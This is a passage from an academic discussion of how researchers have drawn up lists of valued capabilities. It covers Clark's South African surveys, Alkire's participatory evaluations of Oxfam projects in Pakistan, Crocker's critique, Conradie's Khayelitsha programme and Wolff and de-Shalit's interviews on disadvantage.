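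The answers to the "why" questions also gave people's reasons without showing how they weighed them. Clark could not tell whether those who valued Coca-Cola were unaware that it might harm them or thought the benefits outweighed the harm, and he acknowledged that further questions would have helped. Some people said only why something was useful. In a follow-up interview in 1999, Clark explained to a community leader in Murraysburg the difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means. The man insisted that water was valuable in its own right because nothing could happen without it, which is a reason for valuing it as a means.

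Robeyns's objection therefore succeeds against using the opening answers to rank what matters in life. It has much less force against the survey's most useful evidence, which concerns why people value particular goods.

### The Essentials of Life survey

Clark changed the design in a second survey, which he carried out in June and July 2001 with the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash and researchers at the University of Cape Town. Its narrower aim was to find out which needs or capabilities people regard as basic, and where they draw the line between poor and non-poor on each one (Clark and Qizilbash 2007, *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation*).

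They returned to Murraysburg and added two places. Kwanonqaba was a mainly black African township of about 8,300 people next to the coastal town of Mossel Bay. Khubus was an isolated village of around 800 people on the Namibian border. Most of its residents were descendants of the indigenous Nama people, and those with jobs mined diamonds or herded sheep and goats.

The researchers wanted to avoid questions that produce a wish list. Interviewers in a large South African household survey in 1993 had asked what the government could do to help the household most, and what the household needed most. Answers to such questions leave out whatever governments cannot provide and needs that people have already met. A family with a good well, for example, is unlikely to ask for water.

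The new questionnaire instead asked for the most basic aspects of life, described as the bare essentials without which "A PERSON" cannot cope (capitals in the original). People were to think about what anyone needs rather than what they themselves lacked, and interviewers reminded them that they could include things people already have. A woman with a secure home and no job should therefore mention housing as well as work if she thinks everyone needs both.

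Interviewers also asked what level of each aspect is enough to "get by" and what level is enough to "live well". The 1998 survey had asked about a good life in general, so essentials and luxuries could appear side by side. With two levels, someone can say that a person gets by with a shack but needs a brick house to live well. The level for getting by can serve as a cut-off for poverty. Interviewers returned to the distinction several times to make sure that people kept the two levels apart.

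As in 1998, the open questions came first. People named the basic aspects of life, gave each a mark out of ten and stated the two levels. Interviewers then asked about 20 dimensions that the researchers had defined in advance, and ended with questions about the person's own living conditions. The team tested the questionnaire beforehand in Khayelitsha and Mitchells Plain, two areas of Cape Town, and revised it so that people could understand and answer every question.

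The sampling was also more elaborate. The team listed the households in each area, picked a random starting point and visited every nth household. Interviewers used a selection table to choose which adult to interview, so that they did not simply talk to whoever opened the door. If the selected adult was out, they did not interview someone else instead.

The survey produced 941 interviews with people aged 18 or over: 568 in Kwanonqaba, 313 in Murraysburg and 60 in Khubus. Qizilbash and Clark (2002) report in *Poverty, Vulnerability and Vagueness* that only 25 people refused and another 130 were unavailable. They discarded 36 questionnaires because the interviewer had spoken to the wrong person. These are good results for a survey of this kind, but people under 35 were underrepresented. They made up about 39% of the sample and 52% of the adult population in the three areas. Three-fifths of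 the interviews came from Kwanonqaba, so the combined results mostly reflect opinion there.

### What people named first

The researchers sorted the open answers into 30 categories and ranked them by the number of people who mentioned each one.

| Rank | Categories, in order | Number of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Housing or shelter; food; water; work; money or income | Well over 400 each |
| 6–10 | Clothes; education; health; electricity or energy; safety and security | Well over 100 each |
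| 11–20 | Transport; family and friends; sanitation; infrastructure; leisure; land and livestock, own business, and religion (tied); furniture; happiness and peace of mind | Fewer |
| 21–30 | Community development and love (tied); freedom or independence; a better life, oxygen, and respect (tied); blankets and heat (tied); sexuality and sunlight (tied) | A handful each |

The ranking helps to test Robeyns's objection. The question now asked about "aspects of life" instead of "items", yet people still named housing, food, water, jobs and income most often, and health came eighth. This suggests that the 1998 wording was not the only reason people talked about goods and resources.

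The comparison is imperfect, however, because the new question asked for bare essentials, and goods are a natural answer to that. The wording is also uncertain. Clark and Qizilbash quote the reminder to respondents as referring to "aspects of life" that people have or need, but the earlier report on the same questionnaire, by Qizilbash and Clark, has "things" instead. If the earlier quotation is correct, part of the old problem remained.

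Interviewers pressed each person for four answers and then stopped, so the ranking shows what people mentioned first, and something they thought important could still rank low. Freedom ranked 23rd, yet about 96% of those who answered endorsed it when interviewers later named it. A researcher who took the top ten as her capability list would leave out family, leisure and respect, which people may have cared about a great deal.

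Politics probably affected the answers too. Several of the most common answers matched the goals of the Reconstruction and Development Programme, the South African government's plan for improving living conditions after apartheid. Asking about "a person" was a sensible response to the wish-list problem, but Qizilbash and Clark warn that people still could not fully set aside their own situation and were often tempted to ask for things the state might soon provide.

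The new design also lost useful information because, as Clark and Qizilbash describe it, people gave marks and levels for the aspects they named but were not asked to explain why those aspects mattered. The authors recognise that some answers, such as income, are mainly means to other ends. "Work", the fourth most common answer, could stand for earning money, having other people's respect or getting out of the house, and each of these would lead to a different entry on a capability list. Without the person's reasons, the researcher has to guess which one the person meant.

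## Reasoning about values in groups

In both of Clark's surveys people answered alone, so they could not dispute their neighbours' reasons or be persuaded by them. In *Valuing Freedoms*, Alkire (2002) developed a method in which people reason together. A group that has taken part in a development project meets with a facilitator, names the good and bad changes the project has brought, and ranks them. Alkire tried it with three groups of women in Pakistan whose projects the aid charity Oxfam supported.

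She designed the method to evaluate projects, not to produce a capability list. But a record of the changes people value, with their reasons, also shows which capabilities matter to them. People can probably judge a change they have lived through more easily than they can say in general what makes a good life.

Development workers already had many techniques for group discussion. *Participatory Methods and the Capability Approach*, a briefing note from the Human Development and Capability Association, describes the best known of them, Participatory Rural Appraisal, which practitioners developed in India and Kenya in the late 1980s. In one exercise, residents make a card for each local household, sort the cards from rich to poor, and explain why they put each household where they did. Their explanations show what they mean by poverty. Organisations sometimes used such techniques only to reach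 objectives they had already set. Alkire also saw that unsystematic discussions often missed whole categories of things people value, so she gave her facilitators a set of dimensions to use as prompts.

### Where the prompts come from

Alkire adapted her dimensions from the legal philosopher John Finnis. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the procedure, someone asks why she and other people do what they do, then asks the same question about each answer until she reaches reasons that need no further justification. A woman might say she keeps goats to earn money, needs the money for medicine, and wants the medicine so that her daughter will recover. If someone then asks why she wants her daughter to be healthy, she can only repeat herself, because health needs no further justification.

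Clark's interviewers asked respondents a similar question about particular goods. In Alkire's method, philosophers do the questioning once, before any fieldwork, and the facilitators use the results. The encyclopedia lists seven dimensions, none ranked above another: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Each group decides what a dimension means in its circumstances and how much it matters.

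People may not all reach the same final reasons for what they value. A devout woman might say she values health because it allows her to serve God, while an atheist might regard religion as a means to company and comfort. Such disagreement would be a serious objection to a list of constitutional entitlements like Nussbaum's, which sets out what governments should guarantee. It matters less for Alkire's prompts, because a group can skip any dimension it finds irrelevant.

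Omitting a prompt does less harm than omitting an entitlement from a constitution, but people may then fail to mention something they value, as happened when most respondents to the Essentials of Life survey did not mention freedom. Alkire's facilitators in Pakistan used a slightly different set of seven prompts: life, health and security; knowledge; work and play; beauty and environment; inner peace; religion; and empowerment. Crocker (2007) points out in *Deliberative Participation in Local Development* that none of these obviously covers relations with family, friends and neighbours. Friendship still appears among the results that Alkire reports in *Valuing Freedoms*, but a group that took good relations for granted would have had no reminder to discuss them.

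### A session step by step

The members of the project group meet with a facilitator, an educated local person from outside the community. Alkire wanted facilitators to behave as guests. They wore simple clothes, used the local language as far as they could, respected religious customs, and held the meeting at a time and place that suited the women. They encouraged quiet members to speak more and dominant members to speak less. Before and after the meeting, they talked with people informally and dealt with immediate problems in the project.

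People often tell a visitor what they think the visitor wants to hear, which the development scholar Robert Chambers calls "inadvertent ventriloquism". A modest and friendly facilitator is less likely to get such answers. But Oxfam was deciding whether to keep funding these projects, so the women also had a financial reason to praise them, which a facilitator's manner could not remove.

The facilitator begins by explaining that the group will think about all the effects of the project, good and bad, expected and unexpected. She then asks an open question: "what valuable and negative impacts have you noticed?" Participants name changes and discuss them in clusters, whether or not the clusters match the seven dimensions. Towards the end, she raises any dimensions that nobody has mentioned. If religion has not come up, for instance, she asks whether the project has affected participants' religious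 lives for better or worse, and the group may answer that it has not.

At first the facilitators treated the dimensions as an agenda and asked about each in turn, but this seemed mechanical and may have stifled the conversation. The revised order has the same advantage as Clark's decision to ask his open question first.

Participants then rank the changes by importance and try to identify the values behind the ranking. Suppose two women both rank earning their own money first. One explains that she can now buy shoes for her children without asking her husband, and the other says that her family has started to listen to her. Their reasons point to different capabilities, which the group discovers because it has to explain its ranking. The Essentials of Life survey lost this information whenever someone answered "work" and the interviewer didn't ask why.

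Crocker infers that the women ranked the changes jointly, through discussion. A joint ranking benefits from the arguments people have heard, but it can hide the view of a member who disagreed and gave way to someone more powerful. Facilitators can reduce this problem by recording objections next to the agreed ranking.

Finally, the facilitator sorts the group's judgements under the dimensions, adds her own assessment and reports to the funder. The group can respond to the report and influence it, which is unusual, because outside investigators often report to their superiors without showing the community what they have written. After the funder decides, the facilitators return to explain the decision and the reasoning behind the assessments. The group can then set new objectives and choose indicators for monitoring them.

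### Goats, literacy and roses

The three projects were small and depended partly on outside money. Women from four villages near Senghar, in Sindh province, received goats on loan. An organisation called Khoj taught women to read and write at centres near Lahore. Women in Arabsolangi village, also in Sindh, grew roses to sell.

Oxfam already had ways of assessing such projects, including cost-benefit analysis and social impact assessment. In cost-benefit analysis, analysts put a money value on a project's benefits and costs and recommend the project if the benefits are larger. In social impact assessment, they try to anticipate social consequences, especially harmful ones. Neither method gave the women much of a role. Although Robeyns notes that the capability approach can serve as an alternative to social cost-benefit analysis, Oxfam used the women's assessments to supplement its usual methods.

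Of the three projects, cost-benefit analysis suits goat-rearing and rose-growing better than literacy. Goats give milk and kids, and roses sell, so an analyst can estimate what the women gained from either. Literacy is harder to price because, if few employers in the area hire women, a student may learn to read without earning any more. The analysis will then show a cost with almost no benefit.

The women valued many things that have no market price. Alkire's results include friendship and the scent of roses alongside milk and shoes. One member of the goat project said that it had given the women more power over other matters, and described how they now made decisions: "We sit together . . . and whoever gives the best opinion, we do this." An analyst who counted only goats and milk would miss this change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even very poor people can reasonably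 value things other than material wellbeing, such as religion and taking part in social life.

An invented example shows how the two assessments can lead a funder to different choices. Suppose Oxfam can renew either a goat project or a literacy centre, each of which costs 100,000 rupees. The goats bring in 130,000 rupees, and the literacy classes raise the students' earnings by 70,000. The goats do better in the cost-benefit analysis, with a net gain of 30,000 rupees against a net loss of 30,000 for the classes. In the group sessions, the goat owners report little benefit beyond the income they value, while the students say they can now read a prescription and deal with officials without a male relative. The cost-benefit analysis omits these gains, so only a funder who reads both assessments can consider whether they are worth 60,000 rupees, the difference between the two net results.

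The assessments can also conflict in the opposite direction, when a profitable project takes up time that women need for their children or causes quarrels over who controls the money. The facilitator therefore asks explicitly about bad changes.

Cost-benefit analysis can in principle include such effects if researchers ask people how much they would pay for them, but the answers depend on how much money people have. A woman with almost no income can offer very little for being able to read, however much she values it. Her low offer reflects her poverty as much as the importance of literacy.

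Outsiders tend to overlook the same kinds of effects elsewhere. In *Approaching Development Projects from a Human Development and Capability Perspective*, Frediani, Boni and Gasper discuss a study of rural electrification projects in Peru by Álvaro Fernández-Baldor and colleagues. Residents greatly valued being safer at night, keeping in touch with other people and studying in the evenings. The engineers had not planned for or evaluated these benefits. The study also found that most of the projects did not strengthen women's agency, which a count of connected households would not have shown either.

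Alkire's method is weaker when a funder has to compare projects, because each group ranks only its own changes. If the rose growers put inner peace first and the goat owners put income first, their rankings do not show which group gained more. Facilitators made the comparison by sorting all the groups' statements under the same dimensions and judging each project's achievements against those of the others. The women could comment on these judgements but did not make them. The discussions also depended on what participants remembered, and they could credit a project with changes that would have happened anyway.

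### Crocker's grades of participation

David Crocker, an American philosopher of development ethics, and Alkire directed a World Bank project on participation and the values of the poor in 2002 and 2003. He admired her method but thought the women should have had a larger part in it. He distinguishes seven levels of participation by how much ordinary people, whom he calls nonelites, take part in a decision.

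| Grade, from weakest to strongest | What ordinary people do |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Belong to the group but do not attend its meetings |
| Passive | Attend and hear about decisions that others have made |
| Consultative | Give information and opinions to leaders, who have no duty to listen |
| Petitionary | Ask leaders to act; leaders must consider the request but may refuse it |
| Participatory implementation | Carry out leaders' goals and decide at most on tactics |
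| Bargaining | Trade concessions with leaders, using whatever power they have |
| Deliberative | Weigh proposals and reasons together and reach agreements that at least a majority can accept |

People exercise more agency at the stronger grades, but Crocker does not claim that a stronger grade always produces better results. In some places petitioning or bargaining may do more to improve people's lives, and it may help make deliberation possible later.

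Alkire's procedure falls under different grades for the women's relationships with each other and with Oxfam. Within each group, the women reached their conclusions through discussion, which is at least partly deliberative. In relation to Oxfam, their participation was close to the consultative grade, since Oxfam alone decided whether to continue the funding. Crocker suspects that Oxfam felt obliged to consider the women's views, but he doubts that the women believed they had a right to be heard.

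The stage at which people join a decision matters, as well as how they take part. In a chapter based on the article, Crocker (2008) discusses a classification of these stages by Denis Goulet, a pioneer of development ethics. People may join at the first diagnosis of the problem, the discussion of possible solutions, the choice of one, the preparations, the evaluation of work in progress, or the decision whether to go further. Goulet thought that people who join earlier have more influence. Alkire's sessions took place near the end of this sequence, when the goat and rose activities were already under way. Crocker thinks the women may have helped to choose these activities, but this is unclear from Alkire's account. He also corrects Goulet by pointing out that people who join early can still take part passively.

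Crocker mainly proposes that the women, Oxfam and perhaps the facilitators should have deliberated together about whether to continue the projects. He also wants each group to deliberate about its future objectives, not just assess the past. Such deliberation requires a way to handle disagreement, which Alkire barely discusses. The issue hardly arose in Pakistan because the group members were all women and were similar in other respects. If the groups had included men or people of different castes, agreement would have been much harder to reach.

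Language was a more practical obstacle. When the facilitators came back with their reports and Oxfam's decisions, they spoke Urdu, which only some of the women knew, and the communities responded in their own language. Crocker allows that the women may have responded this way to take control of the conversation, but he thinks Oxfam should have included facilitators who could speak with everyone.

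He would also connect the groups. His model comes from Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright, who studied participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, village councils in Kerala, and neighbourhood associations for schools and policing in Chicago. In their model, local groups elect representatives to higher bodies, which share resources, spread good ideas and step in when a local group decides badly. The state funds the groups with few conditions, so they depend less on a charity's approval.

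### How far Alkire's text answers the criticism

Alkire had conceded part of this before Crocker wrote, acknowledging that her method "did not treat in depth" how to combine the information into a decision, or what to do when people contest a choice. She had also discussed deliberative theories of democracy approvingly. Her definition of participation covers discussion, conflict and eventual decision-making by the people an activity directly affects. Crocker proposes adding only the word "deliberation" to this definition.

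However, the procedure falls short of Alkire's own definition of participation. If participation includes decision-making by the people affected, the women did not fully participate in the decision that mattered most to their projects. Crocker is right about this, and Alkire does not answer his objection in any of her concessions.

One difficulty with his proposal for joint deliberation is that groups that depend on the same funder have competing interests, so each would have reason to present its project in the best light. A meeting with the funder might turn into bargaining, in which the group with the most persuasive speakers did best. Alkire also worried that some kinds of participation could "fracture" a community or require a member to act against her conscience. A group that only has to describe what it values can tolerate disagreement more easily than one that must agree on how to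 divide money.

Crocker's criticism therefore matters more for deciding what to fund than for finding out what people value. For the latter, it is enough that the women reason freely among themselves and that someone records the result faithfully. But Alkire reports little about how the discussions went, so readers cannot tell how often the women exchanged reasons and how often they simply agreed. Future studies could easily fix this by reporting what people disagreed about and who changed their mind.

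### Acting on aspirations in Khayelitsha

In a single session, people can revise their views only in response to what others say, not by trying out an idea and finding that it does not suit them. Conradie (2013), in *Can deliberate efforts to realise aspirations increase capabilities?*, describes a programme that gave women in Khayelitsha, a large township near Cape Town, about five years to try out their ideas. She took the idea for the programme from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argues that the ability to aspire improves with practice and that poor people often get little of it.

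Conradie recruited through the street committees of a civic organisation. Of the 180 women who returned a form, the organisation's leaders selected 103, partly for their past involvement and partly for the potential the leaders saw in them. Early in 2006 these women answered a household survey and a long questionnaire about their aspirations. About 50 then came to a life-skills course, held one day a week for eight weeks. In small groups they discussed how race, gender and culture had affected their lives. In one exercise each woman drew her life as a river, with the key moments as features along it.

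Each woman then chose one key aspiration to work on. Conradie had expected the women to work separately and had arranged for community organisations to take one or two each. The women preferred to work together, so she instead raised money for a small work centre made from two shipping containers. Fifteen women received sewing machines and basic training, 15 trained in home-based nursing, 12 in catering and three in hair braiding. In 2010 Conradie interviewed 19 of the women again and added what she knew about six others.

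Conradie judged that 23 of the 25 had gained functionings, ranging from attending a course to running a small business. She considered the gains durable in 15 cases but warned that this could change quickly. One woman fulfilled her lifelong aspiration to work as a home visitor for a health organisation, but lost the job in 2011 when the organisation ran out of money.

The changes in the women's aspirations are more informative for choosing a capability list than these gains. Eight of the 25 had started with plans that proved too ambitious. One wanted to be a fashion designer and became a competent seamstress. Two who had hoped to open guesthouses for foreign tourists turned to catering for local people. Five wanted to go to university but had weak school results, young children and no income, and they took up other work instead. When the women restated their aspirations in 2010, the aspirations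 were mostly more realistic.

The women's plans changed, but they continued to value independence. When Conradie asked them during the 2006 course to state a central goal, nearly all of them mentioned independence or being accountable to themselves. Independence was still central four years later, when one woman said she wanted to sew and sell in order to be financially independent. Experience had mostly changed the women's views about how to reach the goal. Independence, the lasting value behind their plans, belongs on a capability list. A researcher who visited only in 2006 and listed "being a fashion designer" would have recorded a plan that did not last.

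The programme also shows that acting on aspirations can narrow them. In the first survey, 18 of the 25 participants wanted a job or an income, and when the group had to select one aspiration to pursue, it chose activities that could earn money. Conradie thinks these were probably only a first level of aspirations, and that participants also hoped for a better life for themselves and their children. People who can pursue only one goal will naturally choose a practical one, so their choice should not be treated as a complete account of what they value.

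Conradie also found that the wording of a question affected the answers. In 2010, the women answered most of her questions by listing things they had done. But when she asked about the important decisions they had made over the previous four years, they talked about what they wanted from life and what they had discovered about themselves. One said that without thinking about her aspirations she "would still have been sitting in the sun every day". Alkire's facilitators could add such a question to a single session at no cost.

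The longer design gives people time to test their ideas, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Only about half of the selected women came to the course, and by 2010 Conradie could assess just 25. Those who stayed were probably more motivated than most. Conradie had promised to find money and equipment, so she could not be sure whether women told her things in order to receive them. She relied on interpreters, and group members who translated could dominate the discussion. The government was also building houses and paying grants in the area at the same time, and the women said that upgrades to the township had done much to improve their lives. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of their gains and changes of mind would have happened anyway.

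Such a programme also takes far more time and money than an afternoon's discussion. Conradie spent years on this one, which also needed trainers, volunteers and outside funds. A charity with dozens of projects could not do this everywhere, but it could follow one or two groups closely and use what it learned to interpret short sessions with the rest.

### Opportunity Gap Analysis

Mario Biggeri and Andrea Ferrannini developed a more structured design called Opportunity Gap Analysis. According to Frediani and colleagues, it uses existing participatory research tools to organise focus groups, and extends the capability approach to cover change over time. Alkire's participants judged what a project had done to their own lives, while Biggeri and Ferrannini want a community to identify the valuable functionings and opportunities that "should" be guaranteed to all its members. The results can then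 guide local policy.

People answer differently when they think about their community rather than their own lives. A young man with a motorbike may not think of transport when he describes his own life, but he may well include it when he considers what everyone in the village needs. To encourage people to consider others' needs, Biggeri and Ferrannini suggest role-play. A participant who has to argue as an elderly widow, for example, may notice obstacles that had never occurred to him, such as the distance to the clinic. The aim is to build empathy and bring people closer to the standpoint of an impartial spectator. Biggeri and Ferrannini also present such exercises as a way to ensure that people form their preferences under acceptable conditions, which a simple ranking exercise does not attempt.

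Repeating a group discussion over time lets a council track change without relying on people's memories of how things used to be. For example, a group might describe safety after dark as poor before the council installs street lights and as good a year later. If access to work has not improved, the group can also see that this opportunity is still missing.

This gain depends on keeping the dimensions fixed. A group that replaces "safety" with "being able to visit friends in the evening" may have understood its own values better, but its new answers can no longer be compared with the old ones. Alkire saw the same problem with deliberation in general. Conradie's programme let women change their aspirations freely and lost exact comparison as a result. A team using Opportunity Gap Analysis could compromise by keeping a small core of dimensions for comparison and recording new ones separately,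 though this would make meetings longer and the report more complicated.

Role-play can also mislead the group. The young man may be wrong about a widow's life, and the group may accept his account because he argues well. A facilitator can check it by inviting widows to the meeting and asking them to correct him.

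## Revising a theorist's list through interviews on disadvantage

Alkire's facilitators raised their prepared dimensions only near the end of a discussion. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, relied much more on a prepared list. They showed an extended version of Nussbaum's ten capabilities to disadvantaged people, or people who work with them, and asked for comments on every entry.

Wolff and de-Shalit wanted to guide policy in rich countries. Egalitarian philosophers disagree about what equality requires, but Wolff and de-Shalit think most of them would advise a government to identify the worst off and improve their position. To do that, a government must know what being badly off consists of. Nussbaum's list was a natural starting point because she too had written it to guide policy. But Wolff and de-Shalit questioned a philosopher's right to settle such a list, since philosophers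 usually have little experience of disadvantage and may overrate intellectual activities.

### From private to public reflective equilibrium

The interviews were part of a method that adapts reflective equilibrium, a common way of justifying moral views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgements, made in circumstances suited to moral thinking, and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and continues until her principles and judgements support each other.

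For example, a philosopher might hold that people should bear the consequences of their free choices. This principle implies that a single mother of school-age children has no right to benefits if she stays unemployed rather than take a badly paid job with a long commute. In Berges's *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (2006), Wolff calls this result unreasonably harsh. If the philosopher agrees, he has to change the principle, perhaps by considering how the job would harm other parts of her life, but if he is more confident in the principle, he has to give up the judgement that the result is too harsh.

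In the standard version, one person does all of this. John Rawls, who made the method famous, wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that only the author's and the reader's views counted for that book's purposes. Wolff and de-Shalit also move between principles and judgements, but they involve other people. In their "dynamic public reflective equilibrium", members of the public and the philosopher all contribute judgements and general ideas, and the philosopher adjusts these to each other. The method is dynamic because the result stays open to revision as more people contribute.

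Wolff and de-Shalit examine the public's claims as critically as their own and may reject them, whereas Clark mostly took answers at face value. They describe the interviews as joint learning, in which they also hoped to change how interviewees thought about their situation or their work.

Wolff and de-Shalit give two reasons for involving the public. Outsiders can correct a philosopher's biases, and a theory that responds to many people's concerns is more likely to win their support. The first purpose requires interviewing people with experience of disadvantage, who are best placed to correct a philosopher's mistakes about it. The second also requires interviewing taxpayers who have never used a welfare service, because a policy needs their support too. Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed only people with experience of welfare services, so their study serves the first purpose much better than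 the second.

### The interviews in Israel and England

The first round ran from July 2004 to January 2005 and had 38 interviews, about two-thirds of them in Israel and the rest in England. Wolff and de-Shalit chose these countries for convenience, but thought that agreement between two such different societies would be significant. They selected people for their special knowledge from providing or receiving services, rather than at random. Providers included social workers, doctors and staff at centres for asylum seekers, while recipients included unemployed people, patients and refugees. Recipients were harder to reach and made up slightly less than half of the group. A few people had both provided and received services. Wolff and de-Shalit paid nobody but promised everyone a copy of the book.

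This way of recruiting looks circular, since researchers who want to learn what disadvantage is must already have some idea of who is disadvantaged. Wolff and de-Shalit reply that homeless or chronically unemployed people count as disadvantaged on almost any definition. This is a good defence of whom they interviewed, but they may still have missed other disadvantaged people. For example, a woman who has enough money but looks after her sick husband and sees nobody else may be badly off without using any service.

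The second round took place in Israel the following winter, as a check on the first, and involved about sixty people. Only about twenty gave interviews. The other forty or so were social work students with practical experience, who answered the questions in writing after a ninety-minute discussion of the research.

The first-round interviews were semi-structured, so people could talk for as long as they liked, and they followed a set order:

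1. The interviewer explained the project and asked which functionings are most important, without suggesting any.
2. The interviewer then handed over a card that listed fourteen categories, with a short explanation of each, and asked for comments on them in turn.
3. Next came the question of whether the card had left out anything important.
4. The interviewer mentioned limits on money and time, and asked the person to choose the three most important categories and to say where the government should spend more or less.
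5. Finally, people described three signs that someone is doing badly in the area they knew best, such as homelessness or unemployment.

The card listed Nussbaum's ten categories in shortened form and four others. Wolff and de-Shalit had added three of the four after discussing Nussbaum's list with each other, colleagues and people who work in social policy. They included the fourth, complete independence, as a dummy to test whether interviewees were agreeing with everything.

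### What interviewees added and disputed

Before they saw the card, people broadly agreed on health, a home, paid work, education and a sense of belonging. Many also wanted others to value them or find them useful. A surprising number did not mention food, and Wolff and de-Shalit thought this was because they took it for granted. In the much poorer places that Clark and Qizilbash surveyed, food was the second most common answer. Some people named things that reflected their own experience, such as enough sleep, a choice of transport or, in the case of a former Israeli soldier, peace.

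The interviews added only one category to the list, being able to communicate, which includes speaking the local language. A volunteer at a British centre for asylum seekers considered it a precondition for everything else a newcomer needs. A woman who worked with Ethiopian immigrants in Israel said one could identify the worst off among them partly by whether they had mastered Hebrew. Native speakers who cannot explain their situation to an official also lack this ability.

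| Category not on Nussbaum's list | Where it came from | How interviewees responded |
|---|---|---|
| Doing good to others, including showing gratitude | The authors, before the interviews | Mostly enthusiastic, though a few thought it unnecessary for a good life |
| Being able to live within the law | The authors, before the interviews | Mixed; two lawyers rejected it |
| Understanding the law | The authors, after talking to people who help asylum seekers and other immigrants | Support from people who work with poor or disabled clients |
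| Complete independence from others' help | The authors, as a dummy | Many rejected or reworded it; a small minority liked it |
| Being able to communicate, including in the local language | The interviews | Not on the card |

Wolff and de-Shalit added "doing good to others" to Nussbaum's list because they thought the list describes people too much as receivers. Some severely disabled people, for example, are upset that they cannot make a visitor a cup of tea. One interviewee said, "Doing good to others allows one self-esteem."

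"Living within the law" is a less obvious entry. It is meant to cover people such as an unskilled worker who can clothe and feed his children decently only by evading tax or buying goods he knows are stolen. Its proponents think such people are easy to overlook, because anyone who complains about having to break the law risks arrest. The two lawyers objected that many lawbreakers lead good lives, but the category concerns whether a person can live decently without breaking the law. A former prisoner understood it better. He remembered how excited he was when he first started paying his fare on the London Underground.

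In early interviews, people could name as many important categories as they liked and easily reached four or five, so Wolff and de-Shalit set a limit of three to make them think harder. When interviewees had to choose, almost everyone included bodily health. The disabled interviewees did not, because they thought a person could live well without being able to move about freely. Many people ranked bodily integrity highly, and belonging mattered a great deal to most. A man who had once been homeless said that food, shelter and health were worthless without belonging. Nobody put play among the most important categories.

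Interviewees disagreed most about the entries that seem most philosophical. Some were puzzled that critical reflection on one's plans could be an important functioning when so few people seem to manage it. Most thought that relations with other species were unimportant, and one woman who worked with disabled people laughed in embarrassment and called them a luxury. But the formerly homeless man said that dogs matter greatly to people on the street, because looking after a dog teaches them to take responsibility. Several interviewees, not only those who had lived on a kibbutz, also doubted that owning property belonged on the list.

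### Whether the card steered the answers

An interviewee who receives a printed list from two professors may assume that everything on it is important. To guard against this, Wolff and de-Shalit asked the open question first, included the dummy category and invited additions. Most interviewees criticised the dummy category, and none agreed with the whole list, so they were not just being polite.

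The dummy is a weak test of subtler influence, however. Being able to do exactly as one wishes, without relying on anyone, is an extreme ideal that is easy to reject. Someone could reject it and still accept "understanding the law" only because it was on the card. A better test is to compare the card with the answers people gave before seeing it. Health, shelter, work, education and belonging appear in those answers, and so does language, which several people raised. But none of the unprompted answers in the book concerns the law, animals, play or critical reflection. The evidence for these entries is weaker because it consists of reactions to the card.

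A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found no sign that Wolff and de-Shalit had influenced the interviews in a questionable way, partly because they had used the second round to check the first. That check is weaker than the review suggests. Most participants in the second round had spent ninety minutes discussing the research before they answered, so their agreement with earlier interviewees is not independent confirmation. The reviewer was right that it would have helped to publish the exact criteria for choosing interviewees. Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance for their results, which they present as a demonstration of the method.

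### How public the method was in practice

In *Reflective equilibrium*, Baderin (2017) argues that the interviews had less influence than the researchers' account of their method suggests. The researchers had settled the main theoretical questions beforehand and added only one category in response to the interviews. More often, they fitted people's answers into existing categories. For instance, when someone named housing or clothing as most important, the interviewer asked for clarification and steered the person towards the language of functionings.

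The record of changes supports Baderin's criticism. Interviewees questioned property, critical reflection and relations with other species, but Wolff and de-Shalit did not remove any of them. Interviews could apparently lead to additions to the list but not removals. A stricter version of the method would state in advance what kind of objection would justify removing an entry.

Baderin also considers the method vague. If the philosopher and the public each supply principles and judgements, it is unclear which to reconcile first or whose to revise when they conflict. A person's general principles can also conflict with their judgements about cases. Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that people reject the general principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but tend to say that a more talented person does deserve them when given a concrete example. Baderin would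 therefore ask the public only for judgements about particular cases and leave the principles to philosophers. She thinks the public's lack of philosophical training is an advantage, because a philosopher's judgement about a case may already reflect the theory it is supposed to test.

To apply this proposal to a capability list, researchers could describe two people who differ in only one respect, such as whether they speak the local language, and ask whether one is worse off. This would be a better test than asking whether language "is important", since almost anything sounds important on its own. But it only tests entries that someone has already thought of. Interviewees contributed the language category by generalising from their experience, and they might never have done so in a study limited to prepared cases. Baderin accepts that public opinion can provide new ideas in other ways, and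 limits her proposal to how philosophers justify their views. Researchers could therefore use open interviews to find entries, and then use cases to test them.

### Secure functioning

Wolff and de-Shalit also changed what it means to do well on an entry. They argue that people need to be able to keep what they have. A casual worker and a permanent employee may earn the same wage and never be out of work, but the casual worker is worse off because she could lose her job at any time. Wolff and de-Shalit call a functioning "secure" when a person can expect to sustain it.

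The book opens with the true story of an Israeli woman they call Leah. Her father took a second job to relieve the family's poverty, working as a security guard at a supermarket entrance during the Palestinian uprising, when suicide bombers were killing guards. A survey of his income and health would have shown that his income had risen and his health had not changed, although he was risking his life every day.

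Risks can spread from one functioning to another. A person who loses her job may soon be unable to buy food. People also create new risks when they try to protect something more urgent, as Leah's father did. Wolff and de-Shalit cite a report that, during an economic crisis in 2002–03, one in five families in Israel could not guarantee their children proper nutrition. To secure enough food, 24% of families gave up other basic needs, such as medical supplies or continuous electricity. Poorer families also bought cheap, high-carbohydrate food, and diabetes was more than twice as common among those who ate more carbohydrates. A researcher who asked these families only whether they were hungry would have missed most of these harms.

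Wolff and de-Shalit count a risk as a disadvantage only if people take it involuntarily, because they have no reasonable alternative, and others do not have to face it. A mountaineer's risks therefore do not count. Wolff told Berges that being at risk makes people worse off even if they do not know about it, and admitted that this is controversial. It is hard to see how a danger that a person never notices, and that never materialises, makes her life worse. The claim is much more convincing for known risks, which cause anxiety and make it difficult to plan. For example, people may put off marriage or children until they have a steady job.

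The argument for security does not depend much on the interviews, since its main examples come from Sen's writings and from published studies. One of Sen's examples is the honey gatherers of the Bengal forests, who risk attack by tigers to feed their families. The interviews contributed more to the other innovation, which concerns how one disadvantage leads to another.

### Corrosive disadvantage and fertile functioning

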